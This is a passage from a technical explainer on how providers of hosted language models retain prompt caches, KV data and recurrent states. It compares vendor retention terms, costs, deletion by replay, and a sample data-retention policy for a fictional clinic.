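| Google Cloud | Inputs, outputs and derived data in memory, and KV data in encrypted storage | At most 24 hours | One project |
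| Fireworks AI | Prompt data and KV caches, in memory | Several minutes | One account |

OpenAI and Google state a maximum lifetime for cache entries, so their customers can tell users by when the data will be gone. Anthropic states only a minimum, after which it deletes entries "promptly, though not immediately". According to Fireworks AI's *Prompt caching*, entries can last up to several hours, depending on the model and the load. Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic cannot clear the cache by hand, while Google's customers can turn caching off for a project.

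All four providers describe the stored numbers as key-value data, and none of their retention terms mentions recurrent states. That description may be complete for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because outsiders don't know whether their models have recurrent layers. It is clearly incomplete for Fireworks, which serves a model with recurrent layers. Microsoft's catalogue entry for that model, *FW Qwen3.5 397B A17B*, describes a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet layers. Fireworks promises to keep prompt data out of persistent storage, but its terms don't establish whether a recurrent state counts as prompt data.

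The providers also disagree about whether caching is compatible with "zero data retention", under which the provider keeps no prompts or replies after answering. OpenAI allows caching under it, but classes the cached tensors as application state, its term for data saved to carry out a task. Google lists caching as one of the areas where customers must act to get zero retention. OpenRouter's *Is implicit caching prompt retention* argues that caching a customer has asked for is never retention, and treats automatic caching as the open question.

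Anthropic treats stored text differently from the numbers a model computes from it. Under its *API and data retention* policy, prompt caching, which stores those numbers, qualifies for zero retention, but message threads do not, even though Anthropic keeps their text encrypted in memory for at most an hour after the last use. Anthropic explains that excluded features typically store something between requests, but a prompt cache does that too. Anyone who has both a KV cache and the model's weights can recover the text almost perfectly, so the cached numbers are not much safer with them than the text would be.

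### What researchers propose

Fu and colleagues want serving systems to give a recurrent state the same access control and isolation as the prompt that produced it, and to clear or recompute the state at session boundaries.

The first rule affects staff as well as customers. If only clinicians may read a clinic's chats, an engineer who can copy GPU memory has more access than the rule allows. The second rule requires an operator to decide what counts as a boundary, because a chat window can stay open for weeks. Google applies a similar rule to CodeMender, an agent that scans source code for flaws and fixes them. When a scan ends, Google clears the code and related content within seconds, and it deletes the rest of the session record within seven days of the session's start.

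Słowikowski and Majewski recommend treating a model's last-layer vectors as just as sensitive as the original text. They argue that even an imperfect reconstruction can expose names, medical terms or financial figures. Their evidence is narrow, since they tested only short prompts on GPT-2 small and tried no defences. They also had a separate vector for each token, so their results support the rule better for a KV cache than for a recurrent state.

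A simpler argument also supports applying the rule to recurrent states. The model computes a state from the session's text and its own weights, so the state cannot reveal more about the user than the text does. An operator who protects both equally is therefore never too lenient with the state, however good future attacks become, but may be stricter than necessary.

### What stricter rules would cost

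Clearing a state means processing the text again when the user returns. Providers' prices give a rough idea of what this costs. OpenAI calculates that ten requests with the same opening cost 2.15 times as much as one uncached request if it caches the opening, and 10 times as much if it doesn't.

The cost depends on when the operator clears the cache. Suppose a chat grows by 300 tokens at each of 20 turns, to 6,000 tokens, and the user always replies within the cache's five-minute lifetime. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $4 per million ordinary input tokens, $5 for writing to the cache and $0.20 for reading from it. Without caching, the model processes the whole history at every turn:

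300 + 600 + … + 6,000 = 63,000 tokens

Without caching, this costs about 25 cents. With caching, the service writes 6,000 tokens and reads 57,000, for about 4 cents. If the service clears the cache when the chat ends and the user returns, writing the 6,000 tokens again costs 3 cents, whereas reading them from the cache would have cost about a tenth of a cent.

Cost is therefore a good reason to allow caches during a chat, but a weak reason to keep them afterwards. It is a stronger reason for agents with long histories. At the same rates, returning to a history of a million tokens would cost $5 without the cache instead of 20 cents with it, and the user would also wait longer.

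An operator could also argue that there is only weak evidence that free text can be recovered from a recurrent state. This argument has some merit for a purely recurrent model, or for a server that keeps recurrent states and discards the KV entries, but not for complete hybrid sessions.

An operator of such a system could justify keeping its states longer if probes recovered no private information from them in a test with realistic session lengths and at least 1,000 invented people.

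Providers also keep data to detect abuse. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of prompts and replies for up to 30 days. Anthropic requires 30 days of retention for some of its models, including Claude Fable 5.2, and may keep flagged chats for up to two years. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that some serious misuse can be seen only across several interactions.

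This is a reason to keep text, since reviewers and automated filters can read it directly. Also keeping the recurrent state would add little, because someone would have to train a probe for each kind of abuse. Automated filters can check the text without giving the provider's staff access to it. OpenAI now offers zero retention with automated checks on content that stays in storage the customer controls. The checks send OpenAI only limited signals, such as the type of activity involved.

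Legal holds also usually cover the text that people and models wrote. Unless a hold covers the states too, the operator can preserve the text and let the states expire on schedule. The operator should have a lawyer confirm what the hold covers before the next deletion runs.

### When short retention gets in the way of deletion

Replay removes a message from the stored state by rerunning the model on the text to be kept, so the operator must still have that text. Replay is faster from a checkpoint saved before the deleted message. A rule that removes text and checkpoints quickly may therefore leave the operator unable to delete one message and keep the rest.

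Losing the checkpoint matters much less than losing the text, because the operator can still rebuild the session from the beginning using the text. Checkpoints can therefore have short lifetimes, but the operator should keep the text as long as any state computed from it.

If the states expire first, the operator can respond to a deletion request by editing the text, and on the next visit the model builds a new state from what is left. If the text expires first, the operator has to delete the whole session, because nobody can edit the remaining state exactly. Once both have expired, a request needs no further work on that session.

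Stored text is itself a risk, and replay is no reason to keep it after the last state has gone.

The conflict is hardest to avoid for an assistant that keeps a state for months as its memory of a user, while its operator promises to delete all chats after a day. That operator cannot also offer exact deletion of a single message. It has three options:

- **Keep the text for as long as the state.** The operator can encrypt it and allow its use only for rebuilding, but it has to give up the one-day promise.
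- **Let the user hold the text.** The user's device sends the history back when the service needs to rebuild the state. If the user loses the device, exact deletion is no longer possible.
- **Start every visit from a clean state.** The starting state covers only the service's own instructions, so the operator can delete one visit without affecting the others. The assistant then can't remember earlier visits through its state.

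Businesses that use a hosted model often hold the text already, because their software sends the history with every request. They can delete a message by leaving it out of the next request. OpenAI explains that cached data after a changed point no longer matches, so the model has to process the later text again, which amounts to replay. However, the old entry may stay in the cache, where the customer cannot clear it, so numbers computed from the lithium message could remain at OpenAI for up to 24 hours.

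### A policy for a fictional clinic

Suppose the woman asked about lithium through an assistant run by her clinic. The clinic serves Qwen3.8-27B with vLLM on its own machine and handles 300 chats a day, averaging 6,000 tokens each. The numbers in its policy are illustrative, and the last two columns show what would justify changing them.

| Subject | The clinic's rule | Looser if | Stricter if |
|---|---|---|---|
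| Inventory | Check for copies every three months and after each update | The clinic freezes its software version | Sessions start moving between machines |
| Classification | Treat a state like the patient's messages | The state covers only the clinic's own instructions | No case, since a state cannot reveal more than its text |
| Lifetimes | States: 30 minutes after the last message, 12 hours at most. Text: 30 days | Rebuilding a chat takes more than 20 seconds | 95% of patients reply within 10 minutes |
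| Isolation | One cache salt per patient, and two people with access to memory | The assistant handles only public information | Family members share an account |
| Deletion | Finish within 24 hours | Staff have to search long-term memories too | Someone who threatens the patient can open the account |
| Release test | 3,000 mixing trials and 60 test deletions without a failure | The update does not affect the serving software | Several clinics share the server |
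| Records | Keep for one year, without chat content | The law requires a longer period | Many employees can read the log |
| Faults | Turn off the cache within 1 hour, and list affected chats within 24 | Only invented test chats were running | A patient has seen another patient's details |

**Lifetimes.** The clinic keeps text longer than states because text is small, easy to encrypt and necessary for replay. If vLLM saves a 75 MiB checkpoint about every 1,200 tokens, an average chat produces five checkpoints and a similar amount of KV data, for a total of roughly 750 MiB. A month of chats would take up about 6.4 TiB as saved states but only about 216 MB as text.

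The clinic should base the 30-minute limit on its own records of how long patients pause between messages. If almost everyone replies within 10 minutes, a longer limit adds risk and saves little work. Rebuilding a state from 6,000 tokens would take about eight seconds at the speed Ramesh measured for Kimi Linear on a desktop computer. vLLM does not remove states after a set time by default, so the clinic has to add a timer and overwrite the freed memory.

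**Isolation.** T-Systems' *Prefix caching*, a guide from a German hosting company, describes settings the clinic could copy. By default, each access key has its own cache. A customer can narrow this to one session, share the cache across a project or keep a sensitive prompt out of it. The default would not be enough for the clinic, because all its patients' requests would use the same key. Using a different salt for each patient would separate their caches, but patients could then no longer share a checkpoint for the clinic's own instructions, and the server would have to process those instructions separately for each patient.

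**Deletion.** If the woman asks the clinic to delete her lithium message, staff take these steps:

1. Close the chat and discard all its states, including copies in main memory.
2. Find the message and every reply that repeats it, and show her the list.
3. Remove those passages, encrypt the remaining text with a new key and destroy the old key.
4. Build a new state from the remaining text when she next opens the chat.
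5. Tell her what the deletion does not cover. If a doctor has copied her lithium use into her medical record, the clinic may have to keep it there.

Before release, the clinic tests whether one patient's state can influence another patient's replies, which would be its most serious fault. In each trial, one test account mentions an invented drug while another asks about its own medication. A script searches the second account's replies for the invented name. It also compares their token probabilities with those from an otherwise idle server, because the first account's state may change the style of a reply without revealing the name. The clinic runs the trials with caching on and the server busy, since some of the vLLM faults appeared only then.

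If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a rate above 0.1% is unlikely after 3,000 trials with no failures. At 300 chats a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean about one affected chat every three days. Ruling out more than one affected chat a year would take roughly 330,000 trials with no failures, so the clinic should also keep running test chats after release.

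For each of the 60 test deletions, the clinic compares the rebuilt state with one that never included the message. If all 60 match, a failure rate above 5% is unlikely. The clinic also sends the same 5,000-token text from two patient accounts and checks that the second gets no cache hit, not even for the clinic's instructions. The text is this long because a shorter one might not reach a checkpoint, and the test could then miss a fault.

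**Records.** For each state, the clinic logs the creation and deletion times, the machine, the software version and the results of its tests. The log identifies states by random numbers rather than by the hashes the cache uses to look them up, because someone who had those hashes and the salt could hash a likely message and check for a match.

If replies turn into nonsense or mention another person's details, staff turn off prefix caching. If the problem continues, they take the server out of service, because the states of active chats may be mixing too. They try to reproduce the fault with invented chats and don't send the software's developers a copy of memory from real chats.

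Staff then use the log to find which chats were running at the time. If patients' chats are spread over 12 hours a day, a four-hour fault could affect 100 of them. Staff check the replies in those chats and contact every patient whose details may have reached someone else. The privacy officer decides whether to notify the regulator. The GDPR normally allows 72 hours for notification.

### If the clinic uses a hosted model

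A clinic that rents a model can't set when the provider's cache expires, but it can limit what is cached. With OpenAI's newer models, it can mark the end of its own instructions as the only point to cache. OpenAI then processes the patient's messages without caching them and charges the full input price each time. If the clinic also wants to cache the chats, a separate cache key for each patient helps stop one patient from testing guesses about another's messages.

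On Google Cloud, the clinic can turn off only durable caching, or turn off in-memory caching as well. Google doesn't let customers use their own encryption keys for durable caching, so the clinic could not make those copies unreadable by destroying a key. If the clinic has promised patients that nobody will keep their text, it would have to avoid the Anthropic models that require 30 days of retention. Anthropic's arrangement for US health data covers prompt caching but not message threads.

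A clinic that rents an open hybrid model should ask the host in writing whether its terms for KV caches also cover recurrent and convolution states, when the host deletes the last checkpoint, and whether any copy leaves GPU memory. The clinic should also check who receives the data. Microsoft warns that when customers use Fireworks' models through its platform, their data leaves Microsoft's systems and different rules apply. Until the host answers, the clinic can promise patients only that it will delete its own copies.
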